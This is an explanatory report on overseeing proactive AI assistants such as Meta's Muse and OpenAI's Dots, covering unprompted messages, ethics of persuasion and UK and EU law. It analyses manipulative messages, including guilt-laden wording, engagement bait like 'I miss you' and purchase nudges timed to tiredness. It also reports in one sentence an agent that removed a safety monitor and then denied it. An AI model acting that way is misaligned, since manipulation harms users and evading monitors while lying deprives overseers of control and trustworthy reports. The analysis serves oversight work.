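# Oversight of AI assistants that contact and advise people without being asked

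## What proactive personal agents are and how they work

A proactive personal agent is an AI assistant that has a lasting memory of one user and can start contact or work without a request. It reads what the user lets it read (mail, a calendar, data from a phone or a watch) and occasionally sends an unprompted message, which is a reminder, warning, question or suggestion that the user did not ask for at that time. The provider is the company that runs the agent and decides its training and instructions. Software assistants are an old ambition. The investor and blogger Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, points back to Apple's almost forty-year-old "Knowledge Navigator" concept video. In the autumn of 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, brought proactive agents to a mass market. Meta's is called Muse and OpenAI's are called Dots.

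### What counts as proactive

With an ordinary chatbot, the user starts the exchange and chooses its subject by asking a question. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity, by contrast, as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. This is a good starting definition, but it is too broad because it could include an alarm clock, since an alarm set for seven also sounds without anyone asking at seven.

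*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity relative to the instruction in force. The system must itself introduce something that the instruction does not entail, such as an occasion for help or a moment to speak. It must have had a real alternative, which can be silence. It must have chosen its action based on beliefs about the user's aims, the surroundings and the likely consequences. And it must aim at a benefit that the user endorses or that serves a shared task. This definition correctly excludes an alarm set for seven o'clock, because the user fixed the time and the sound in advance and left the system nothing to decide. It also excludes a scheduled task such as "every Friday, summarise my unread mail", however clever the summary, because choosing the wording of something already requested does not count.

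OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe two features released on 29 September. The first is automations that start when something changes in a connected app, where the user describes what to follow and what to do with a match. The second is Dots, which take a goal and keep working on it between conversations. An automation may look just as proactive from outside because it reacts to live events, but it follows a rule the user wrote.

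Some messages fall between requested and proactive. "Tell me if anything important comes in" is an instruction, but it leaves the agent to decide what is important and when to say so, and much of what the agent then does would be proactive under Tang and colleagues' definition. A workable test for rule-writers is whether the user could have predicted the message and its timing from the instruction alone.

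Two features of this definition need adjusting for oversight. First, the term "proactive personal agent" here includes long-term memory, because Muse and Dots keep one and much of the trouble they can cause comes from it. Tang and colleagues are right that proactivity itself doesn't require long-term memory, since an agent that met its user a minute ago could still decide to interrupt. Second, the definition requires a benefit that the user endorses. Read strictly, this excludes messages sent purely to raise the provider's sales, which are what an overseer most needs to catch, so it is better to treat the benefit as something the provider has to show.

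Health researchers have worked on similar systems for years. A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a health programme that uses current data about a person to decide when to send support and which support to send. A phone app might suggest a short walk after an hour of sitting, but not while the user is driving. The designers set the possible moments and messages in advance, and a rule chooses among them based on the person's situation. Tang and colleagues treat a JITAI with such a rule as a special case of proactive service. Two JITAI terms also apply to proactive agents. A decision point is a moment when the system chooses whether to send something, and a decision rule uses what is known at that moment to select a message or send nothing. The main difference is that a clinician can read every message in a JITAI before the first patient joins, whereas a general agent writes its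 own messages, on any subject.

The other older field is persuasive technology, which is designed to change what people think or do without forcing them. One example is a step counter that congratulates its wearer. Some persuasive technology uses nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options or changing prices much. Many unprompted messages only inform, such as "your train now leaves from platform 4." An agent that knows its user's history can inform, persuade and nudge in one sentence. For example, "You have missed the gym twice, shall I book Thursday?" mentions the missed visits, encourages the user to go back, and nudges by filling in a day.

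### One message from start to finish

The running example is an invented assistant with 20,000 users, who have each given it access to their email, calendar and watch data. For each user, it decides five times a day whether to send a message, which makes 100,000 decisions a day in total. At 10.40 on a Tuesday, one user, Ines, receives an email that moves a client meeting to Thursday at three, when she has a physiotherapy appointment.

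The assistant starts with the new email, the calendar, and pulse and movement data from Ines's watch. Software can use the watch data to guess whether she is busy. Oh and colleagues want designers to keep observed facts separate from inferred states, such as attention or confidence, and to update both as evidence arrives. The clash on Thursday is a fact, but Ines's stress would be a guess from her pulse, and a message based on that guess needs more caution.

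Memory lets the assistant tell how much the clash matters. In August, Ines mentioned once that she had waited two months for this appointment. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once. Memory also carries old errors forward. For example, Ines may have changed clinics since August without telling the assistant.

Oh and colleagues list three kinds of trigger for an agent's search for useful work: a request the user already has under way, an outside event such as the arrival of an email, and a review the agent starts by itself. The invented assistant relies on reviews. At 11.00, its next decision point, it checks what is new and decides whether any of it deserves a message.

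The choice to speak or stay silent is the heart of the matter, and Tang and colleagues give it a precise form. The agent has four modes. It can stay silent, ask a question, assist with information or a draft that the user may reject, or act, which means using tools, committing resources or changing something in the outside world. It settles the mode, the content and the channel together, as a single action, because a suggestion that merits a card on a screen may not merit a buzz on the wrist. Two filters come before any weighing: they remove whatever the user has not authorised and whatever carries too great a risk of severe harm. The agent then compares the best remaining option with silence:

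Δ = value of the best permitted message or action − value of silence

Value here means the benefit to the task plus the long-run benefit the user would endorse, minus drawbacks such as interruptions, the burden of questions and the effort of doing the work. A positive Δ favors sending a message. Silence is harder to value because an agent that stays silent now can still speak later.

Suppose Ines is in a meeting at 11.00. A message then would be worth 10 to her and the harm from interrupting her would be 6, for a net value of 4. At 14.00 the message would be worth only 9, since some of the free slots may have gone, but the harm from interrupting her would be 1, for a net value of 8. So at 11.00 Δ is 4 − 8, or −4, and the assistant should wait, even though speaking at once would be better than never speaking. These numbers are made up, and nobody can reliably measure any of the quantities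 they stand for. Tang and colleagues offer the scheme as a language for analysis and do not assume that existing systems solve it. In an agent built on a large language model, the decision rule may be little more than a page of instructions and the model's own judgement, which is much harder to inspect than a threshold.

Some evidence supports giving waiting this weight. When Oh and colleagues presented scenarios to 30 people, they often turned down help that competed with a task in progress. They accepted it when the agent did the work in an inactive period, even if the result needed correcting. They also favoured a delay when immediate help posed no conflict over resources or deadlines. Thirty people's judgments of scenarios cannot establish how millions behave in daily life, but the preference is clear enough to design around. Current agents are poor at acting on it. In the same paper,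 the team tested 23 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on simulated projects lasting seven to ten days, and even the strongest had particular trouble putting off work that competed with the user's own. Scores for doing useful work correctly correlated only weakly (0.31) with scores for timing, so a provider that shows its agent is good at tasks has shown little about whether the agent holds back when it should.

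At 14.00 the assistant composes its message and must decide how far to go. Oh and colleagues distinguish three depths of intervention. The agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for review, or act without further confirmation. Ines's assistant could look up free times and hold them ready, propose a new time to her, or write to the client directly. Wording matters as much as depth. The assistant could write, "Your client meeting now overlaps with physiotherapy on Thursday. Shall I propose half past four?" It could also write, "You are about to miss physiotherapy, after waiting two months for it." Both messages are based on the same facts, but the second puts far more pressure on her.

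In Tang and colleagues' model, the agent updates its beliefs about Ines when she accepts, refuses, ignores or corrects a message, or undoes its result, and those beliefs inform its later choices. Her reactions don't change what the agent is allowed to do. A separate ledger records what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and only a verified act of consent, change of scope or withdrawal can alter it. If Ines accepts ten proposed times, the assistant may predict that she will accept an eleventh, but it still needs her permission to write to her clients without being asked.

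Oh and colleagues are looser on this point and would let the depth of intervention reflect the agent's estimate of trust, alongside the user's stated preferences and earlier delegation. For an overseer the ledger is the better rule, though the agent can still use its estimate of trust as a reason to hold back further than the permissions require. Their own study gives a reason to be strict, since participants' trust fell sharply after the agent intervened just once at a depth other than the one they wanted, even though the outcome was correct. Returning to the preferred behaviour did not necessarily restore that trust.

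### What is on the market

The earliest of the current products mostly briefed their users. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse, launched in September 2025, did research overnight based on the user's past chats and presented the results as cards in the morning. Google's experimental CC emailed a summary of the day ahead, drawn from the user's mail, calendar and files, and prepared drafts for the user to send. Both products delivered their briefings at a more or less fixed time and decided only what to cover.

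Later products contact people during the day. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, says the startup Instinct started this wave of products "in a way", and reports that its agent messaged users from the outset to tell them what it could do. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was by then responding with Duet. Siegler's earlier survey also included Google's Gemini Spark, still in beta, and Microsoft's Autopilot.

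Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. It runs in a chat window that resembles a text thread, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. It makes suggestions unasked, based on what it remembers. In Meta's example, it turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. It continues longer tasks after the user closes the app and comes back to the user when something changes. It checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and a separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) collected users' accounts of Muse cancelling forgotten subscriptions and negotiating down an internet bill.

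Dots do similar work inside ChatGPT. A Dot can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next steps, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Users define what it may do on its own. Since 28 October it has also been able to send proactive text messages to some American subscribers, with updates that OpenAI says "may be relevant". OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a Dot does with and without approval. It notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal without being told to. When it finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, it checks the shop's price-match policy by itself but starts the refund request only once the user approves. Purchases through Wallet, ChatGPT's payment feature, also need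 the user's approval, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*.

These products spread quickly. At launch, Dots were unavailable to personal subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and were off by default for large organisations. By 2 December, OpenAI had opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default in its Enterprise plan.

The approvals that the companies describe for Muse and Dots apply to actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email, making a payment or filing a refund claim. Messages to the user need no such approval, which is understandable because asking for it would itself require a message. But this means that "the user stays in control", in the sense these companies give it, applies to the agent's actions and hardly at all to its advice.

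### Why providers want the agent to speak first

One reason for an agent to contact people first is that they do not know what to ask. Siegler calls this the "blank page" problem. Somebody arrives with a single idea, often a friend's, tries it, and gets little more than a demonstration. A tool that can do anything makes the problem worse, because the range of possible requests is overwhelming. A message such as "this invoice is due on Friday, shall I prepare the payment?" shows the user what the agent is for. Siegler, who tested Muse and Dots and likes both, reports modest daily benefits, such as a reminder to answer a message before its stated deadline, and thinks that saving even five minutes per task adds up.

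The other reason is that contact keeps people coming back. Siegler says so plainly, and considers direct nudges far more effective at this than Muse's Feed. He also thinks people will switch off an agent that pings them too often or reveals too much of what it knows.

At first, the provider would send the same messages for either reason, but this changes as the user learns. Once Ines knows that her assistant can reschedule meetings, she no longer needs messages telling her so, but the provider wants her to return as much as before. Because it fears annoying her, the provider holds back, but only enough to keep her from leaving, and many messages can be useless to her without being irritating enough to drive her away.

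### What is different for oversight

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the answer can be judged against the question. An unprompted message has no such standard. The agent chose the subject and the moment, so a message can be accurate, polite and well written and still be one the agent should not have sent. Oh and colleagues make the same point about any work that nobody requested, where the agent must judge whether, what, when and how to act as well as do the work correctly. Users cannot easily check that judgement because they see only the messages the agent sends. When it sends nothing, they cannot tell whether it was right to stay silent or failed to warn them of something.

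Hardly anyone else can check an unprompted message either. Competitors, journalists and regulators can all see a misleading billboard advertisement, whereas an unprompted message goes to one person, is worded for that person, and draws on memories that no outsider holds. Meta promises each user a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, which helps that user but does not let anyone compare what different users received. Later in 2026 the company intends to offer a version that encrypts the user's data and conversations with a key that only the user holds. This would be good for privacy, but it would also prevent Meta itself from reading the messages and checking them.

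The invented assistant's errors and biases can be hard for any one user to notice. If it chooses wrongly at one decision point in a hundred, it makes 1,000 wrong choices a day, but the average user meets one only every twenty days. If it is slightly more likely to suggest purchases late in the evening to users whose watches show that they slept badly, each of them receives only an occasional tip that looks harmless. The pattern is visible only in data combined across users, which someone has to arrange to collect.

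## Which unrequested interventions are justified

Even an overseer who could read every message the assistant sent would need a standard for telling good messages from bad ones. Philosophers, economists and designers have argued about such standards for decades, mostly using examples like pension forms, cafeteria counters and exercise gadgets. Their answers need some adapting before they apply to an agent that writes to one person at a time.

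### Persuasion by design

B. J. Fogg, the Stanford researcher who founded the study of persuasive technology, defined persuasion in *Persuasive Technology* (2003) as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception. A deceptive message is therefore not persuasion, even if its tone is gentle. The definition also depends on intention, which makes it hard to apply to an agent that composes its own messages. No employee meant Ines to feel guilty about missing physiotherapy. But the provider chose what to train the agent for, and if it rewarded messages that users act on, it may have trained the agent to use guilt.

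Fogg's later paper, *A Behavior Model for Persuasive Design* (2009), argues that people act when they have the motivation, the ability and a trigger at the same moment. Some triggers are signals, which only tell someone already willing and able that it is time to act ("the claim form is due on Friday"). Others make the act easier ("shall I open the form?"). A third kind, which Fogg calls a spark, tries to supply missing motivation ("you lost money this way last year"). A signal needs little justification because it leaves the user's aims unchanged, but a spark needs a good deal.

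Fogg also explained why software needs closer oversight than a human persuader. Software can keep asking indefinitely, whereas a salesman eventually gets tired or embarrassed and stops. It can also affect a person's emotions without being affected by them, and it cannot take responsibility for the result.

In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999), Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed eight principles for designers. Two of them hold that a motive or outcome that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion is also unethical when technology is used to persuade. Designers are responsible for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted, including those they did not want. They must respect users' privacy as much as their own, and any technology that passes personal information to a third party deserves close scrutiny. Persuasive technology must not misinform. Designers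 should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The last principle, which the paper calls the golden rule of persuasion, is that designers should never try to persuade people of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

The obvious problem with the golden rule is that designers differ from their users. A product manager who likes being pushed to run at six in the morning may see nothing wrong with pushing a night nurse to do the same. The best reply is that the rule only forbids messages, so passing it doesn't justify sending one. It still forbids messages that designers send to others but switch off for themselves.

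The exception to disclosure is a bigger problem, because a provider could invoke it for any trick that works only when people don't know about it. An overseer can drop the exception and lose little, since some evidence suggests that honest designers rarely need it. Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), told people that a form about end-of-life care had a preset answer meant to influence them, and the preset answer still influenced their choices.

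### Better off by whose judgement

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed the best-known test of a nudge, which is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level has to justify it by the diners' view of what is good for them, not her own. The test suits a personal AI assistant unusually well because the assistant knows a lot about its user and can also ask them what they want, while a cafeteria manager has to guess for hundreds of strangers.

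In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden argues against assuming that people always have true preferences that would appear if we removed their mistakes. Suppose a diner takes whichever of cake or fruit is in front. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might still feel more like cake when he sees it first. This would not be an error of reasoning, so the manager arranging the food would have no hidden preference to serve. Sugden would rather give people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, and leave the choosing to them.

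Sunstein answered an earlier version of this argument in *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (2018) by distinguishing three kinds of case. Often people know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it, as satellite navigation helps a driver who has chosen the destination. People also often recognise that they have a self-control problem and welcome help with it. Sunstein concedes that in other cases the nudge itself shapes the preference, and then several incompatible nudges may pass the test.

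Sugden's objection therefore barely weakens the case for the deadline reminder, but it seriously weakens the case for a bedtime suggestion. At eleven at night Ines wants another episode, and at seven in the morning she wishes she had gone to bed. It is not obvious that the morning preference is her real one. Even if she says she ought to sleep more, she may not want software to tell her so. The agent can ask her, but this helps only if it asks before it starts steering her, because after six months of bedtime messages her approval may be a result of them.

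### Steering that learns, and influence that hides

*"Hypernudge": Big Data as a Mode of Regulation by Design* (2017), by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, describes systems that arrange choices for one person, watch what that person does, and immediately rearrange the choices in response. These systems also send data back to whoever runs them and draw on patterns across the whole population. A simpler nudge, such as fruit placed on a cafeteria counter, stays the same and is visible to every diner. Yeung argues that the newer kind of steering is powerful and hard to notice, and that ticking a consent box cannot justify it because nobody can foresee what a constantly changing system will do to them.

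If Ines ignores a plain message from a proactive assistant but answers one that mentions her waiting time, the next message may mention it too. After a few dozen rounds, the assistant could be using her weak points even though nobody decided that it should.

It is still unclear how powerfully an assistant can steer its user. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that training and prompting a model to persuade increased its effect more than personalising its arguments did. But those were mostly single conversations about politics, while an agent can advise someone for months and remember what it learns about them. Personalisation can also benefit the user, since a reminder that fits Ines's week annoys her less than a generic one. Yeung's strongest point, and the one that depends least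 on how powerful the steering is, is that a user who agreed to the assistant in September has not agreed to whatever it has learned to do by March.

*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, gives the most useful definition of the wrong involved. It defines manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh, and coercion openly takes away their acceptable options. Manipulation differs from both because people do not know it is happening and could not easily find out, so they act on reasons somebody else planted while believing the decision was theirs.

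Critics of the hidden-influence account point out that some manipulation is visible. The victim of a guilt trip, for example, usually knows what is going on and gives in anyway. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is wrong because manipulators do not care whether their influence shows people the reasons that bear on their choice. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can answer that a guilt trip also hides the fact that the speaker picked the words for their effect. This reply is persuasive when the speaker is an AI agent. Ines can read every word of a message about her missed appointment, but she cannot see the five gentler versions the assistant dropped because she had ignored ones like them. Klenk's account is still useful because it covers an agent whose training rewarded it only for getting a response, even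 if nobody hid anything.

### When silence is the wrong choice

All the arguments so far have been against speaking. A human secretary would be fired for watching Ines pay a forged invoice and saying nothing, but an assistant that followed these arguments timidly would do the same because she had not asked.

John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism, but he accepted warnings in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Because a warning adds a relevant fact and leaves the decision to the person, it seems unlikely to violate anyone's autonomy, and withholding the fact may well do so.

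The case for intervening unasked is stronger when a person has come to rely on the assistant. Once it has caught three overdue bills, Ines will probably stop checking for a fourth. If the assistant then says nothing about it, she is worse off than if she had never had an assistant.

Warnings can be justified even when most of them are wrong. Suppose 20 of the invented assistant's 20,000 users receive a forged invoice in one week, and the assistant flags 18 of them. It also flags genuine invoices for 1% of the other users, about 200 people, so only about one warning in twelve is correct. If half of the 18 people act on the warning and each would otherwise have lost €1,500, the warnings save €13,500. The 200 people with genuine invoices spend perhaps two minutes each on a needless check, or less than seven hours in total. A bedtime suggestion that was right one time in twelve would have no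 comparable benefit to outweigh the nuisance.

The duty to warn is better confined to what an assistant notices while doing work the user has already authorised. Providers will be tempted to ignore this limit. A duty to warn can seem to imply a duty to look for problems, and the assistant would then need access to everything. Even within the limit, the assistant may misinterpret what it notices. Ines may have skipped a tablet because her doctor told her to stop, so "did you take your tablet this morning?" is a better message than "you have missed your tablet". She should also know what the assistant does not watch for, so that she does not rely on it for that.

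### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published standards on these matters. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Most unprompted messages arise in such situations.

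OpenAI takes a middle position in the dispute between Sunstein and Sugden. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the relevant passages. OpenAI says the model should consider how a person might respond if given missing information, shown overlooked consequences or offered a chance to think again. For example, the model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they may regret it later. But OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism, and that a prediction of what users might eventually decide is not a decision they have made. The model should also check with users when it sees an opportunity they might want. This approach suits unprompted messages because it lets the agent raise a matter without treating it as settled.

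OpenAI's new rules on memory matter just as much. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, reports that the model should not use or mention information about a person merely because it is available. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and not treat a single request as a lasting preference. On sensitive matters or costly actions, it should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically stops to ask when the payee's bank details have changed, which is the right response to Ines's forged invoice.

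According to Mowshowitz, the update left OpenAI's older red lines unchanged. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. That edition also forbids the model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal in itself. If a user on the free plan is short of money and is wondering whether to upgrade, the model should say that the free plan may well be enough. OpenAI had already written, when it presented an earlier version, that its models should avoid steering users to serve an agenda.

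The ban on seeking revenue covers goals the model adopts for itself. The model may still pursue goals that follow from legitimate instructions, such as a company's instruction to mention a partner's products. Whether the resulting message is acceptable then depends on the other rules, so overseers need to check the instructions as well as the model.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes it as an attempt to teach the chatbot how to think and not only what to do. It is more direct about engagement than OpenAI's document. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled. Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. It may appeal to emotion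 only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic thinks something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not turn it against them, for instance by having it create false urgency. Claude should also share relevant information by default, rather than stay silent, unless something outweighs this.

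Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, so they are useful for holding a provider to its word but are poor evidence of how an agent behaves. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the update the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Unprompted advice involves many difficult cases, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model through such cases.

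### Four questions for a single message

Four questions carry over what is sound in these arguments:

1. Would the user want this message on reflection?
2. Would it survive an honest explanation of why the agent sent it?
3. Can the user easily refuse it, along with others of its kind?
4. Who gains if the user does as it suggests?

Judging whether Ines would want an intervention on reflection requires evidence, because without it the provider will guess in its own favour. Her stated wishes are good evidence, and so is a choice she made at leisure and kept to. Her taps on earlier messages are weak evidence because the messages may have prompted them. If the agent has no evidence, it can ask once or keep quiet. The exception is a grave and urgent harm, such as fraud, which almost everyone would want to hear about.

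A provider can test a message by writing out the true reason for sending it, including the data used, the inference drawn and any payment received, and imagining that reason printed underneath. If the provider would be unwilling to print it, the message should not be sent, whatever its benefits. No provider would print "we are suggesting this purchase tonight because you slept badly", for example. Surprise parties, which people sometimes cite against rules like this one, pass the test because the host can comfortably explain everything an hour later.

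Refusing should take one tap and should stop all messages on that subject, including reworded ones. The user should not lose anything unrelated by refusing. If Ines has to switch off fraud warnings to stop shop offers, she cannot easily refuse the offers.

A provider profits in some way from nearly every good message its agent sends, so profit alone cannot make a message unjustified. It does call for stronger evidence that the message is justified. The question is whether the agent would have sent the same message, in the same words, if the provider earned nothing from it.

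The table applies the questions to four messages that the assistant might send Ines.

| Message | Wanted on reflection? | Survives explanation? | Easy to refuse? | Who gains? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your insurance claim is due on Friday. Shall I open the form?" | Yes, she began the claim | Yes | Yes | Ines | Send |
| "You've slept badly three nights running. How about bed by eleven?" | Unknown | Yes, if the guess is stated as one | Only if one "no" ends the subject | Ines, if the guess is right | Ask first |
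| "Your running shoes are worn out. Our partner has them at 20% off." | Possibly | Only with the payment disclosed | Only if offers have their own switch | The shop and the provider, perhaps Ines | Hold back unless it is the best offer |
| "I miss you." | No sign of it | No | Hardly | The provider | Do not send |

The deadline reminder passes because Ines chose the goal herself, which Sunstein calls the destination, and the assistant only reminds her when to act. Small changes would make it unjustified. If the assistant told her the deadline was Friday to get her moving, when it was really a week later, the message would fail the explanation test, even though the lie might help her.

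The bedtime suggestion is the hardest to judge. Watch data can look much the same whether Ines is falling asleep or lying still watching a film, and she may be up at night with a sick child. She gave the assistant access to the data, but under OpenAI's new rules that access alone doesn't justify bringing up her sleep. A better first message would be, "Your watch suggests you've been sleeping less this week. Would you like me to mention that kind of thing?" If she says yes, her answer justifies later suggestions. If she says no or doesn't reply, the assistant should drop the subject. If she had told the assistant in August that she wanted to be in bed by eleven, it could have skipped the question.

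Whether the partner's offer is justified depends on how it compares with other shops' prices. Suppose the shoes normally cost €150 and the discount brings them to €120, while another shop sells them for €105. The message is true, but Ines would pay €15 more than necessary and never find out. OpenAI's example of a Dot that spots a price drop on a television and prepares a refund request also involves a purchase, a price and a suggestion, but there the money goes to the user. A message about shoes could be justified if the assistant searched all shops, named the cheapest and disclosed any commission. Even then, the assistant should not use Ines's tiredness or a recent payday as a reason to send it.

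"I miss you" is the worst of the four messages, though it looks the most harmless. If a rule sends it to anyone who has not opened the app for six days, an honest explanation of why it was sent would undermine it. This holds even if software can miss people, because the rule does not depend on any feeling. The message is also harder to turn down than a reminder, because ignoring someone who misses you feels unkind. Anthropic's research on how AI can weaken people's hold on their own beliefs and choices treats attachment and dependency as factors that make the harm worse, so the message would do the most damage to the people most likely to answer it.

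One defence of companion apps, some of which use emotional appeals of this kind, is that their users may want an affectionate character and know that it is fictional. If Ines had set up such a character and asked it to write to her in the evenings, the message would be part of a fiction she chose, and it could pass the tests of reflection and explanation. It would still fail if the provider timed it for the moment she seemed about to leave. The law in some places may also forbid such timing, but an overseer can reject the message even where it doesn't.

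## What the law requires

Most of the rules that bind an agent like Ines's were written for shops, advertisers, banks and social networks. In the last weeks of 2026, regulators in Britain and Ireland told the makers of personal agents that these rules apply to their products too. The rules are strict about the data used to produce a message and about messages that sell something. They put far fewer limits on messages that only give advice, and hardly any on messages that a provider sends to get an adult to return.

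### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute on AI agents, so four regulators apply older law to them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, the Information Commission (better known as the ICO) enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers on what the regulators expect of firms that bring such products to market.

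Neither document adds a legal duty, but in the letter the regulators complain that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore, a former deputy director of the Government Digital Service, thinks the government itself is further behind, because nobody senior has published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. The issue already arises when an assistant reminds someone to renew a parking permit and offers to do it for them.

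Consumer law gives the broadest protection. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and a business may also have to compensate its customers. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the CMA has been able to impose these penalties without going to court since April 2025.

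The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbids traders from misleading consumers, leaving out important information or applying undue pressure where this is likely to change a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, pay, keep a product or use a right under a contract. Telling a user that her insurance claim is due on Friday when the real deadline is a week later could break this rule, because making a claim uses a contractual right. Advising her to sleep more probably could not break it. Some practices are illegal whatever their effect, including false claims that an offer is about to end and persistent, unwanted sales messages.

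The ban on undue pressure may be particularly well suited to regulating agents. It covers a trader that exploits a position of power over a consumer. A company whose software has read a customer's mail for a year arguably holds such a position, although an overseer should not count on a court agreeing.

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. The CMA (2026) said that day that an agent must work in the way its supplier presents it, and that users must get the right information at the right time and be able to easily control what the agent accesses and how independently it works. The terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA.

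Most of this advice concerns permissions and actions. For example, the CMA and ICO recommend that users check how much an agent can do without asking them. An overseer should read the duty to give users easy control as covering messages too, because a user who can block an agent's purchases but not its nightly suggestions to buy things doesn't have much control.

Data protection law applies earlier, when the agent uses someone's information to decide whether to write. The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, requires a legal ground for each use of personal data and restricts companies to the purposes they have specified. It protects health data and other "special category" data more strongly. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, says in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that users and the wider public must be able to "meaningfully understand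 and control" how Muse uses their data. Meta has also agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme. In November the ICO also published initial expectations for consumer agents, in a notice that reminded developers of their existing responsibilities. The ICO's Richard Nevinson had said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026).

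More detailed rules are coming. The ICO collected evidence about AI agents until 20 November on six themes, including security, logging and which company is the "controller", the one legally responsible for the data. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

For now, the most useful guidance on unprompted suggestions is in the ICO's advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It finds that AI agents do not create a new set of data protection duties for advertisers but may change how existing ones apply. A system can combine a person's conversations and behaviour to infer something they never said and would not expect it to work out. Companies must understand which inferences influence the choice of an ad, and people must be able to recognise an ad and understand how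 their earlier conversations may have affected it.

Children have additional protection under the ICO's Children's Code, which requires online services to be designed with children's best interests in mind. MLex's *Meta to get follow-up from UK data privacy watchdog after US settlement* (2026) reports that the ICO contacted Meta in August about its products. Meta's Muse is for adults only in the UK, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). But the code applies to services that children are likely to use, so a minimum age in the terms is not enough if the provider doesn't enforce it.

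### The European Union

The EU has gone further and banned some manipulation by AI outright. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
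3. Someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so even a truthful message could breach it, but it does require significant harm.

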